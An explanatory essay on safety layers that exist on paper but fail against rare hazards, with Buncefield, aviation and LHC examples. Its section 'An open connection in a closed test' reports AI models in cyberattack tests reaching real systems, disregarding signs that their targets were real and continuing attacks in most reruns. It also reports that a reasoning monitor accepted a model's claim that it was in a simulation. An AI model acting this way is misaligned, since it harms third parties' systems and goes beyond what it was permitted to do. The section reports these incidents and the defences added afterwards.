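# Pseudo-redundancy: safety layers that appear on the diagram but do not work when a rare hazard occurs

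## What a safety layer is and what a second one is supposed to add

Chemical plants, aircraft, hospitals and railways use several safety layers against their hazards, so that an accident requires more than one failure. Engineers call the layers redundant when more than one could do the job alone. In pseudo-redundancy, the system's diagram shows more layers than actually work against a particular kind of hazard. The extra layers exist and usually work against ordinary trouble, but when the rare hazard occurs, only one layer still works, and it is often a person.

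### One tank and its layers

A fuel tank that fills from a pipeline, for example, needs protection against spills. A gauge displays the fuel level in a control room, where an operator watches it and stops the transfer when the tank is full. A float switch near the top of the tank has its own wiring. If the fuel lifts the float, an automatic cut-off closes a valve on the inlet.

A safety layer, or barrier, is a device, system or human action meant to stop a hazard from becoming an accident. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, surveyed the terms that different industries use for this (defence, protection layer, safety function, safety critical element) and found no common definition. His own covers anything from a single component or human action to a large system of people and machines, provided that someone planned it to prevent, control or mitigate an unwanted event. Sklet also uses a scheme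 from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, in which an active barrier consists of a sensor, a decision and an action, each supplied by a machine or a person. On the tank, the float, its relay and the valve make one complete barrier. The gauge only senses, so it becomes part of a barrier only when an operator reads it and stops the flow. A diagram that shows the gauge, cut-off and operator as three separate boxes therefore contains only two barriers.

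Definitions also differ on whether training, audits and maintenance count as barriers. They make barriers work better but do not themselves stop fuel, and Sklet classes them as influences on risk. Other definitions are looser. *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, records an objection that the Norwegian regulator's wording, read literally, would let almost anything pass as a barrier. SINTEF prefers to keep the word for planned measures that act after something has already gone wrong. The definition matters because a loose one makes it easy to add a layer to a diagram.

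A demand is an event that requires a barrier to act against a hazard, for example when a fuel transfer runs too long and the tank is close to overflowing. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the barrier fails when that happens. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry, divides PFD into four bands. The least reliable band runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and the most reliable from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. A cut-off that fails once in 100 demands is on the boundary between the two least reliable bands.

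Coverage is the share of demands that a barrier handles successfully. For a single kind of demand, it is one minus the PFD. The separate term is useful because coverage differs between kinds of demand. The float switch may catch 99 of 100 overfills but no leaks through the tank floor.

### The arithmetic of a second layer

If demands come ten times a year and the cut-off, with a PFD of 1 in 100, is the only barrier, the tank spills about once in ten years. Suppose the operator is a second barrier and also fails once in 100 demands. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both barriers fail on the same demand is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands, and the tank spills about once in a thousand years. To match that, a single device would need a PFD on the border of the standard's two highest bands. A third independent layer with a PFD of 1 in 100 would lengthen the interval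 to 100,000 years.

The physicist Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, writes the rule in general form:

*P* = *P*₀ × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here *P*₀ is the probability that the hazard would end in the accident with none of these barriers in place, and each *q* is the PFD of one barrier. For N similar devices, each with PFD *p*, any one of which suffices, the product of the PFDs is *p* to the power N. *Probability of failure on demand of safety instrumented function* (Iddir, 2015) cites this version from the reliability standard ISO 12489. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method common in the chemical industry, is essentially this multiplication with rules about which layers can be counted.

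Sakharov limits the formula to one specified sequence of failures with one specified consequence, and he calls its independence assumption strong. For the tank, the product holds only if both barriers are in service, can detect this hazard, and have time to act, and if neither depends on the other or on something they share.

### Where the product breaks

A barrier's PFD is usually an average over time rather than a constant. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), guidance from an industry group on electronic safety systems, treats average PFD as the time-averaged likelihood of being in a failed state. A cut-off that works all year except for three and a half days has an average PFD of about 1 in 100, but on those days its PFD is 1 and the operator is the only protection left. Multiplying the average PFDs of the cut-off and the operator still gives the right long-run figure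 if the operator's lapses are unrelated to the days when the cut-off is dead. If the cut-off is dead in the same week that the control room is short of staff, both are more likely to fail together and the product is too optimistic. A cut-off can also be dead for a long time. The tank that overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005 had a separate high-level switch that could not operate.

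Detection can fail even when nothing is broken. Sklet distinguishes a barrier's reliability from its effectiveness, using gas detectors as an example. Their reliability is the probability that they give a signal if gas reaches them, while their effectiveness also depends on their type, number and placement. A working detector in a corner that the gas never reaches is still reliable in this sense, but it detects nothing. Likewise, fuel leaking through the tank floor does not lift the float at the top, so the switch correctly stays still while the spill grows. The operator may notice the leak, because the gauge will show the level rising more slowly than the pumped volume implies. A PFD for the switch that came from tests with rising fuel does not apply to this hazard.

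Sakharov adds up the time needed to detect the abnormal condition, evaluate it, send the signal, move the actuator and bring the physical system to its protected state. He requires the total to be shorter than the time before damage becomes unavoidable. If the tank has 20 centimetres left when the high-level alarm sounds and the fuel rises one centimetre a minute, the operator has 20 minutes to prevent an overflow. Noticing the alarm takes 4 minutes, checking that the reading is real takes 6, reaching the pipeline company by telephone takes 5, and the flow takes another 2 to stop, for a total of 17. If the company later raises the pumping rate by half, the 20 minutes become about 13 and the operator can no longer prevent the overflow, even though the alarm, the telephone and the procedure have not changed. At the LHC, some beam faults cause damage within one or a few turns of the ring, each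 of which takes about 90 microseconds. No chain of detection and action can finish in time for the fastest of them, so the designers rely on blocks of absorbing material that work without detection or activation.

Dependence between the layers causes the largest error in this calculation. If the designer saves money by driving the cut-off from the operator's gauge instead of a separate float, a stuck gauge defeats both layers at once. This is a common cause failure, and by Sakharov's formula for such cases, even a 1-in-1,000 chance of it raises the joint failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Norwegian petroleum rules require "sufficient independence between barriers". Under the accompanying guidelines, as SINTEF quotes them, a single fault should not be able to impair several important barriers at once.

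The shared element may also be a person. McLeod (2016), in *Issues In Assuring Human Controls in Layers-of-Defences Strategies*, calls human performance the most widely relied-on barrier in the process industries. He includes both the people who act as controls themselves and those who inspect and maintain the engineered controls. On a small site, the same employee may test the float switch and watch the gauge, and bring the same mistaken idea of what level counts as full to both tasks.

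### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Nuclear engineers gave the practice of stacking barriers its modern name, defence in depth. In a 1999 description quoted by Sklet, the International Atomic Energy Agency said its purpose was "to compensate for potential human and mechanical failures". The agency called for successive barriers against the release of radioactive material, measures to protect those barriers, and further measures to protect the public if the barriers do not fully work. Layers can sit at different points along the path to harm. The cut-off prevents a spill, and an earth wall around the tank keeps spilled fuel from spreading.

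With a second layer, safety no longer depends on a single mechanism. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, thought this had made many high-risk technologies largely proof against single failures and called it an enormous engineering achievement. He added that the same defences make the system opaque to the people who run it and reduce much of their work to monitoring. According to *Layered Defenses for Safety Critical* (2014), a post on embedded software, several layers are effective only if together they cover all relevant faults and leave no single point of failure. Adding layers does not by itself meet that condition, since ten layers against overfilling do not protect against a leak.

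James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, also supplied the picture through which most people now know the idea. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, on which the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, later suggested Swiss cheese as the image. In *Human error* (Reason, 2000), published in the *British Medical Journal*, each slice is a defensive layer and each hole is a weakness in it. The holes keep opening, closing and moving. Some come from active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are created by designers' and managers' decisions and can lie dormant for years. An accident happens when holes in many slices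 momentarily line up.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose objections Larouzee and Le Coze set out, criticizes the Swiss cheese model for assuming that barriers are independent and for leaving it partly to chance whether the holes line up. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, does describe the holes as opening and closing at random. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US health agency for care quality, acknowledges that the holes may not be independent. In its example, hospitals try to prevent surgery on the wrong side of the body by labeling the X-ray, marking the patient's skin and checking the records, but in an emergency the same hurry can undermine all three checks.

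Larouzee and Le Coze defend the Swiss cheese model as a shared picture that lets engineers, managers and regulators talk about an organisation as a whole, and they cite Reason's statement that he never meant it to be a testable scientific theory. This is a fair reason to use the picture to start a conversation, but it doesn't justify counting the slices and multiplying their failure probabilities. People in that conversation can also read the picture differently. When Perneger tested health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model, only about half read the arrow as a path towards an accident.

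The more serious gap for pseudo-redundancy is that the picture has a fixed number of slices and does not show which of them are present for a given hazard. A layer that never works against some hazard could formally be drawn as a slice with a permanent hole, since Reason allowed for long-lasting holes. But a hole suggests a defect that can be repaired, whereas the float switch has no defect and was never a slice against leaks. The AHRQ entry has the better reading because it ties each slice to "a particular hazard". On that reading, the tank needs one drawing for overfills and another, with one fewer slice, for leaks.

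### Nominal and genuine redundancy

A barrier is live against a hazard at a given moment if it is in service and able to detect the hazard, decide and act in time. Nominal redundancy is the number of barriers on a diagram or in an analysis. Genuine redundancy is the number of independent live barriers against a given hazard. A system has pseudo-redundancy when its nominal redundancy exceeds its genuine redundancy for some class of hazard. When everything is in working order, the tank has a nominal redundancy of two against both overfills and leaks, but its genuine redundancy is two against overfills and one against leaks.

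"Pseudo-redundancy" is a descriptive label, not an established term in reliability engineering. Sakharov contrasts "nominal redundancy" with genuinely independent barriers, and *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security* (Donnelly, Abuhmida and Tubb, 2022) uses a similar term for control systems. The standard vocabulary has separate terms for the different ways a layer on the diagram can be missing in practice.

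| How the layer is missing | On the tank | Standard expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Out of service | The inlet valve has seized open and nobody knows | Unrevealed fault, unavailability; bypass, if someone switched the layer off |
| Disabled by a shared cause | One power failure stops both the gauge and the cut-off | Common cause failure |
| Blind to the hazard | The float switch cannot register a leak through the floor | Lack of effectiveness or functionality, incomplete coverage |
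| Too slow | The operator needs 17 minutes and has 13 | Inadequate response time |
| Reliant on the same person as another layer | The operator who missed the gauge is also the one who must answer the alarm | Human dependence, lack of independence |

The residual class consists of hazards that the automated layers do not stop and that therefore reach the person. On the tank, these are the leaks. An invented example shows why they need to be assessed separately. Of 1,000 demands, 990 are overfills and 10 are leaks. The cut-off stops every overfill but no leaks, so it fails on 10 demands, or 1 in 100. Tested on the same 1,000 demands, the operator misses 5 overfills and 5 leaks, which is also 1 in 100. Multiplying these failure rates predicts one joint failure in 10,000 demands. The actual rate is 5 in 1,000, fifty times as high, because no other barrier was working for the 5 leaks that the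 operator missed.

The operator's misses need not cluster in this way. If the operator missed only 1 leak in 100, the same rate as for everything else, multiplying the two barriers' failure rates would give the correct overall figure of 1 in 10,000. But a leak would still meet only one working layer, with a PFD of 1 in 100, although the diagram shows two. In both versions, each barrier's own record shows 99 successes in every 100 demands.

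## Layers that are installed but out of action

An overfill cut-off can fail to work when a tank overfills because it broke months earlier and nobody noticed. A float switch rarely has to operate, and a broken one looks the same as a working one until the tank overfills or someone tests the switch.

### Unrevealed faults

A cut-off can fail by closing the valve when nothing is wrong, which everyone notices because the delivery stops. It can also fail by losing the ability to close the valve, and this may give no sign. Some devices run diagnostics that report certain faults at once. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, calls the dangerous failures that diagnostics miss "undetected". The chance that a device has one of these unrevealed faults grows until somebody carries out a proof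 test, a periodic test meant to expose them.

How much protection this costs depends on the failure rate and on the time between tests. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derive the average. Suppose that dangerous faults arrive at random at a constant rate *λ*, and that a technician tests the device at intervals of *τ* and leaves it as good as new each time. At a time *t* after a test, the probability that the device is already dead is

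*PFD*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*λt*)

Averaging this from one test to the next gives

*PFD*avg = (1/*τ*) ∫₀^*τ* (1 − e^(−*λt*)) d*t* = 1 − (1 − e^(−*λτ*)) / (*λτ*)

When *λτ* is small, 1 − e^(−*λt*) is close to *λt*, which rises linearly from zero just after a test to *λτ* just before the next one, so its average is about *λτ*/2. The factor of one half appears because a device found dead at a test has, on average, been dead for half the interval.

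A float switch that fails dangerously once in 50 years and is tested every year has a *λ* of 0.02 a year, a *τ* of one year and an average PFD of 0.01. With this average, the switch can work for decades and then be dead for about six months. If nobody tests the same switch for ten years, *λτ* is 0.2, and the average PFD is 0.10 by the linear approximation and about 0.09 by the exact formula. By the end of the tenth year, the chance that the switch is dead is 18%.

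Ordinary use can reveal faults, just as a test can. A valve that has to close every week will show a fault within a week, whereas a barrier against a rare hazard may go years without a demand, so its fault may only show when the barrier is needed. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) as the reliability measure for systems that face less than one demand a year. They also calculate that a device with two dangerous failures per million hours will pass about 56 yearly tests before it fails one. A long run of passes is therefore normal for a good device, but a test that cannot detect the fault produces the same record.

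Multiplying the averages of two layers adds a further small error. If the technician tests both switches on the same day, both are most likely to be dead just before the next test. The average of (*λt*)² over the interval is (*λτ*)²/3, while the product of the two averages is (*λτ*)²/4. For two of the switches above, with yearly tests, the joint PFD is about 1 in 7,500, not the 1 in 10,000 that multiplying the averages gives.

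### What the formula leaves out

The larger errors come from assuming that each test finds every fault and leaves the device as good as new. HSE's guidance gives several reasons why tests can be incomplete. Nobody can test a canister of explosion-suppressing powder by firing it and then put it back in service. Some components cannot be tested in the usual way while the plant is running, and other tests would expose workers to pressure or toxic material. A detector can also pass every test despite being in the wrong place, a fault that Lundteigen and Rausand call a test-independent failure.

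People can also disable a device while testing it. Suppose the technician forgets to reconnect the float switch after one test in 50. Each time this happens, the switch's PFD is 1 until the next test. The long-run average becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03, three times the *λτ*/2 estimate. Moving from yearly to monthly tests would cut *λτ*/2 from 0.01 to less than 0.001, but the forgotten reconnections would still contribute 0.02, because every test is a new chance to forget. If the staff misunderstand the device and leave it disabled after every test, its PFD is always 1.

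### Buncefield

This happened at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, the fifth largest fuel distribution site in the United Kingdom. The COMAH Competent Authority, which consists of HSE and the Environment Agency, regulates major hazard sites. After the criminal trials had ended, it published *Buncefield*, the fullest official account of the causes.

At 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005, unleaded petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge measured the petrol level and displayed it on a screen in the control room. At 03:05 on Sunday the gauge stuck, and the screen kept showing the same level while the petrol continued to rise. Three alarms, named "user high", "high" and "high-high", depended on the same gauge reading. Because that reading stayed below their set points, none of them could sound. The supervisors habitually let a tank fill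 until an alarm sounded before they acted.

Higher up, the tank had an independent high-level switch with its own sensor. If the tank's floating lid rose that far, it would lift a hanging weight, which would raise a magnet and trip the switch. The switch would then sound a final alarm and close valves on the incoming pipelines. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had added a lever so that a technician could raise the magnet by hand and check the circuit. The switch worked when the lever was horizontal, and raising the lever simulated a full tank. Lowering it was useful only on switches that detect a low level, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch.

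A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After the periodic tests, the lever stayed either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it. The tests could not reveal this because the technician raised the lever to run them. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), first issued seven months after the accident, warned that such a switch can appear to work when tested but be inoperative in normal use. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

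By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the tank roof. In the still air a white vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers saw it and told the staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump. The cloud exploded almost immediately, probably because of a spark as the pump started. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed no one, and the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and lasted five days. One consequence was a review of LOPA studies for fuel tanks.

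A diagram of the protection against overfilling could have shown six boxes.

| Layer on the diagram | Its state after 03:05 |
|---|---|
| Supervisor watching the gauge | The display had frozen |
| User high, high and high-high alarms (three boxes) | All three relied on the frozen reading |
| Independent high-level switch with automatic shutdown | Disabled, because no padlock held the lever |
| Red emergency stop button on the control room screen | Nobody had ever connected it to the valves |

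The six boxes contain only two complete barriers. The gauge, its three alarms and the supervisor formed one barrier, which worked only if the gauge moved and the supervisor responded. The high-level switch was the other, and it was already inoperable. At most one barrier was therefore working when the transfer began, and none was working from 03:05. A working stop button would not have added a barrier, because somebody first had to know that the tank was too full. Several supervisors did not know that the button was a dummy. To stop that pipeline in an emergency, they had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site. The wall around the tank could hold back liquid but not vapour, and its joints leaked once the fire had damaged the sealant.

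The frozen reading was itself a clue that the gauge had failed. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the pipeline's rate before a late increase, about 1,400 cubic metres would have entered the tank between 03:05 and 05:37, nearly a quarter of its capacity, while the level on the screen did not change. But the supervisors had no display of the flow in that pipeline and could only infer it from how fast the tank filled, which they read from the same gauge. Shortly before the explosion the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. A single screen served all the tanks, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. There is also evidence that the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when a level stayed still during a delivery, but the depot had not upgraded.

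People often count on the operator monitoring the instruments to catch a hazard when those instruments fail, but at Buncefield the operator could not detect what the alarms missed.

### Why people live with dead layers

The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. The supervisors sometimes freed it by "stowing", which meant raising the gauge to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called Motherwell, whose staff never properly identified the cause. Because each fix worked for a while, the fault looked like separate small nuisances. The supervisors logged only some of the failures, and the Operations Manager did not know how frequent they were. According to Macleod (2025), in *Buncefield*, a look back at the human factors, the staff had given up logging them by the time of the accident.

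The depot also kept tanks in use without a working high-level switch. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the switch on Tank 912 did not work, but the tank stayed in use and the switch was not replaced until 1 July. Tank 911, a very busy petrol tank, operated for at least nine months without a high-level switch. An average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 100 allows nine months of downtime only once in 75 years.

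Lundteigen and Rausand call this known unavailability, as opposed to the unknown unavailability of a hidden fault. Knowing that a layer is out of action helps only if someone puts another in its place. Where an operator could not confirm that a switch was working, HSE's alert suggested close supervision and dipping, which is measuring the level by hand without the gauge. At Buncefield, management never examined the two weak layers together, and people seem to have assumed that each made up for the other. The Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge made the depot more dependent on the switch, which was frequently disabled, and that this in turn made it more dependent on the gauge.

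Some of the staff saw the danger. One supervisor asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. Others brought a small alarm clock into the control room and sometimes used it to remind them that a tank was nearly full. Macleod explains that they worked out the time from the remaining space and the filling rate, and did this for the one pipeline over which they had some control. This improvised layer was sensible and independent of the gauge, but it could not cover the line that filled Tank 912, because staff did not know that line's flow rate.

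The judge at the criminal trial blamed the failings on slackness, inefficiency and complacency. Macleod calls the supervisors' alarm clock a cry for help. Throughput at the depot had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and with overtime the supervisors sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days. They were partly responsible for these hours, because they resisted the hiring of another supervisor, which would have cost them overtime pay. But setting an alarm clock suggests they had not become indifferent to overfilling. Complacency better describes the managers, who had the authority to replace the gauge and no system for finding out how often it stuck.

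Staff also soon come to treat an alarm that sounds often during normal work as a reminder instead of a warning. When storage was short at Buncefield, supervisors let the tank level pass the "high" alarm and, less often, the "high-high" alarm and even beyond. Nothing bad followed, and the written procedures did not say when this was acceptable. Automatic cut-offs that trip falsely tempt staff to switch them off. If a cut-off trips falsely four times a year and a real overfill comes once in ten years, staff sit through 40 false trips for every real one, and each false trip interrupts a delivery. Disabling the device ends these interruptions the same day, while the overfill it was meant to prevent comes, on average, ten years later and perhaps on someone else's shift.

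Maintenance gives people a legitimate reason to bypass a layer, but a long bypass can add more to the probability of failure than all the hidden faults do. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate this for a pair of devices, either of which is enough to provide protection. Each device has one dangerous failure per million hours, is tested yearly and takes a month to repair. Hidden faults give the pair a PFD of about 1 in 39,000. If technicians disconnect both devices while they repair one, and the plant keeps running, the repairs add about 1 in 700, more than fifty times as much. If the plant is stopped during repairs, they add nothing, because there is no hazard to protect against. The calculation assumes that technicians end the bypass when the repair is finished. A forgotten bypass can become an unrevealed fault as soon as the people who knew about it go home. At Buncefield, the shift handover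 form had been designed for a single pipeline, which was not the one that fed Tank 912.

### An open connection in a closed test

A similar failure has occurred in software testing. AI companies measure how well their models can attack computer systems by giving them a fictional target in a closed environment, where isolation from the internet is meant to keep the attack away from real systems. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during such tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

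Anthropic had deliberately run the tests without another layer, the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its released models, because they would have interfered with measuring what the models could do. The bypass had a good reason, but it left safety dependent on the isolation of the test environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration of the environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first report on the matter, traces the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests, neither of which knew the connection was open.

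The fault went undetected for months. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January 2026, but Anthropic began to search its records only in late July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. The first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January incident. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the partner's own account, reports that such events occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Ordinary monitoring tools were of little use for finding them because these tools also flag most of the attacks that a model is supposed to carry out in a test, which is an extreme form of the nuisance alarm problem.

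The statement that there was no internet access acted like the frozen gauge. It was accurate while the isolation held, but once the isolation failed, it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic considered this a large part of the explanation. In its September assessment, it excused the models less, because they had tended to disregard or misread considerable evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to take harmful actions to finish the task. One model stopped after recognising that its target was real, but its restraint was a weak last barrier, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from intermediate points in that case.

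Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, which amounts to a proof test before each demand. It also wants the limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, so that they still apply if the isolation fails. It has added monitors that can block actions during a test. When Anthropic checked its new monitors against the three incidents it had studied in depth, the blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reviews the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed one incident because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was only a simulation.

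## Layers that fail from one shared cause

Two layers can both pass their tests and still fail together. They may share a cause of failure, such as a power cut that stops both a tank's gauge and its cut-off valve, or a failure may spread from one layer to the next. For example, if the valve's motor short-circuits and blows a fuse that also feeds the alarm, the alarm loses power too.

In a lecture on dependent failures, Zio (2025) cites the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama as an example of a common cause and the 2003 blackout in northeastern North America as an example of a cascade. In the blackout, the components shared a load, so when one failed, the others had to carry more and became more likely to fail too.

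Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, another set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that engineers still have no generally accepted definition of common cause failure after almost five decades of analysis. They split the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several items to that root cause. If one technician sets both the gauge and the cut-off for the wrong fill height, the root cause is the mistake and the coupling factor is that the same person sets both devices. Better training would address the root cause, and sending a different technician to each device would remove the coupling.

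### The corrected formula

For two barriers, Sakharov adds a term to the simple product:

*P*(both fail) = *q*c + (1 − *q*c) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

Here *q*c is the probability that a shared cause defeats both barriers when they are needed, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their probabilities of failure on demand when no shared cause is at work. Since *q*c is usually small, the result is roughly *q*c + *q*₁*q*₂. Better individual devices reduce *q*₁*q*₂ but may leave *q*c unchanged.

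To estimate *q*c, analysts most often use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fixed fraction *β* of each device's failures comes from causes that disable all the devices at once. For two devices with the same PFD *p*,

*P*(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

If *p* is 0.01 and *β* is 5%, the shared part is 0.0005 and the independent part is 0.0095², or about 0.00009. The two layers therefore fail together about 6 times in 10,000 demands, whereas multiplying *p* by itself gives 1 in 10,000. Shared causes account for about 85% of the joint failures. The version Rausand and Lundteigen derive for devices tested on the same day gives 6.2 in 10,000.

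A third identical layer lowers the figure only from 5.9 to 5.0 in 10,000, although multiplying the three layers' failure probabilities would give one in a million. Halving *β* for the original two layers would lower it to about 3.5. The model somewhat understates the benefit of a third layer, because a real shared cause may leave one of the three working. The nuclear industry's alpha-factor model allows for this by estimating how often exactly two, three or more devices fail together. NASA used it to analyse up to eight parallel communication lines on a space vehicle and showed that each extra line helped less than the one before. Its analysts lacked launch data, so they used failure rates from nuclear plants.

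The result depends heavily on *β*, which analysts often choose using a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions and produces values from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves and from 0.5% to 5% for the logic between them. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. An older checklist, from 1987, can produce values from 0.1% to 30%. Across that range, the joint failure rate of the two layers above rises from about 1 to about 30 in 10,000.

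Field data suggest that the usual values are too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with operating staff. They recommended raising *β* from the industry data handbook's 5% to 12% for shutdown valves, from 7% to 15% for gas detectors and from 5% to 20% for fire dampers. At 15%, the two layers fail together about 16 times in 10,000. Installations varied widely around the average, with some having no common cause failures for certain kinds of equipment and others having a great many.

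### Four engines in one ash cloud

On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 was flying at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean when one of its engines shut down. The other three failed before the crew could fully respond. Investigators found that volcanic ash had clogged all four engines. The aircraft glided down, 80 nautical miles from land, and the engines restarted only after it had left the ash cloud. The crew then landed in Jakarta.

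The sociologist John Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) explains why the loss of all four engines in the ash cloud unnerved the industry. A 747 can fly relatively safely on one engine, and engineers considered even a single engine failure unlikely. If, for illustration, each engine stops on one flight in 10,000 and the failures are independent, all four stop on one flight in 10,000 trillion. In the ash cloud, however, each engine was almost certain to stop. A fifth engine of the same kind would have drawn in the same air and stopped too. The spare engines protected the aircraft against a broken part in one engine, which is a much more common event, but not against ash.

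Confidence in the spare engines had also made the crew a weaker safety layer. Because the industry thought it practically impossible for all four engines to fail, it taught pilots to treat any sign of this as an instrument fault. The remaining safeguard was altitude, which gave the crew time to glide out of the ash and restart the engines.

The shared cause can also lie inside the devices. When the first Ariane 5 rocket flew in June 1996, its guidance computer and the backup ran identical software. Both shut down when the software produced a number too large for the system to handle, and the rocket broke up. Maintenance can also introduce a shared cause. On a three-engined Lockheed L-1011, the same personnel checked all three engines and refitted their oil lines without the sealing rings. Airlines that want to fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans must have different people do the same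 maintenance job on each engine. This removes one coupling factor, the shared maintenance staff, but would not have protected the engines from the ash.

### When one failure causes the next

In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two wing engines still gave enough thrust, but fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. Each system had its own pumps and fluid reservoirs, and the pumps drew on power sources of different designs. None of this helped, because the same fragments could reach all the lines. The crew regained some control by varying the power of the wing engines, and some of the passengers survived the landing.

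Extra units give such a cascade more places to start. Downer imagines very unreliable engines, each of which fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on a single engine, and the engines fail independently. It is lost if any engine explodes or if all of them stop. With *n* engines, the chance of losing it is

1 − (0.99ⁿ − 0.09ⁿ)

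This comes to 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. Having four engines almost eliminates the chance that every engine stops, but it nearly doubles the chance of an explosion. Boeing used a similar argument, with very different probabilities, to claim that its 777 was safer with two engines than with four.

Designers limit cascading failures by separating components and shielding them from one another. For example, American regulators require engine casings that can contain broken fan blades. Deciding how much separation is enough takes judgement. When Boeing certified the 747-400, the American and European authorities had identically worded rules on separating redundant wiring. The Europeans interpreted theirs more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring late in the process, so two versions of the aircraft exist.

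### Duplication and diversity

A duplicate is a second copy of a device. A diverse layer does the same job as the original device in a different way, so a cause that makes the original fail is less likely to make it fail too. On the tank, each part of the cut-off could have either kind of backup.

| Part of the barrier | Duplicate | Diverse alternative | What could still defeat the diverse pair |
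|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A second float switch of the same make | A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank | One technician sets both for the wrong fill height |
| Power | A second supply from the same switchboard | A battery | A flood reaches both |
| Signal path | A second cable in the same duct | A radio link | Both signals go to one faulty relay |
| Actuation | A second inlet valve of the same type | A switch that stops the pump at the far end of the pipeline | Both wait for a command from the same relay |

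Duplicate devices protect well against faults that affect one device at a time. *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016), on accelerators such as the LHC, attributes most failures in electronics to power supplies, cables, mechanical parts and connectors, and recommends redundancy for these. A second connector is useful if the first works loose, but it adds little if a design error or a flood affects both.

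The LHC has both kinds of backup, and Sakharov follows them from sensor to actuator. A fault in a magnet's power supply shows up first in electrical measurements, then as a shift in the beam's position, and finally as particles striking the equipment, so three physically different kinds of sensor can detect it. But they may all depend on the same equipment to remove the beam from the ring. Sakharov concludes that engineers have to assess independence over the complete path from measurement to action, because two different sensors that rely on one actuator are not two independent barriers.

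An otherwise duplicated system can also contain a single path. The monitors that detect lost particles send their data through two digital channels over a redundant optical link, but before that there is only one sensor and one analogue signal because, according to *Beam Loss Monitors at LHC* (2016), nobody has found a way to split a signal that spans nine orders of magnitude. The beam dump, which removes the beam, needs at least 14 of its 15 kicker magnets to fire. *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016) lists the loss of two magnets among the failures that should never happen in the machine's lifetime.

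Loss of power is easier to deal with, because the designers made it safe. If the beam-loss electronics lose power, they switch to a passive state that protects the machine. If a power cut hits every channel at once, the physicists lose running time, but the machine stays protected. A spring that closes the inlet valve whenever the power fails could protect the tank in the same way.

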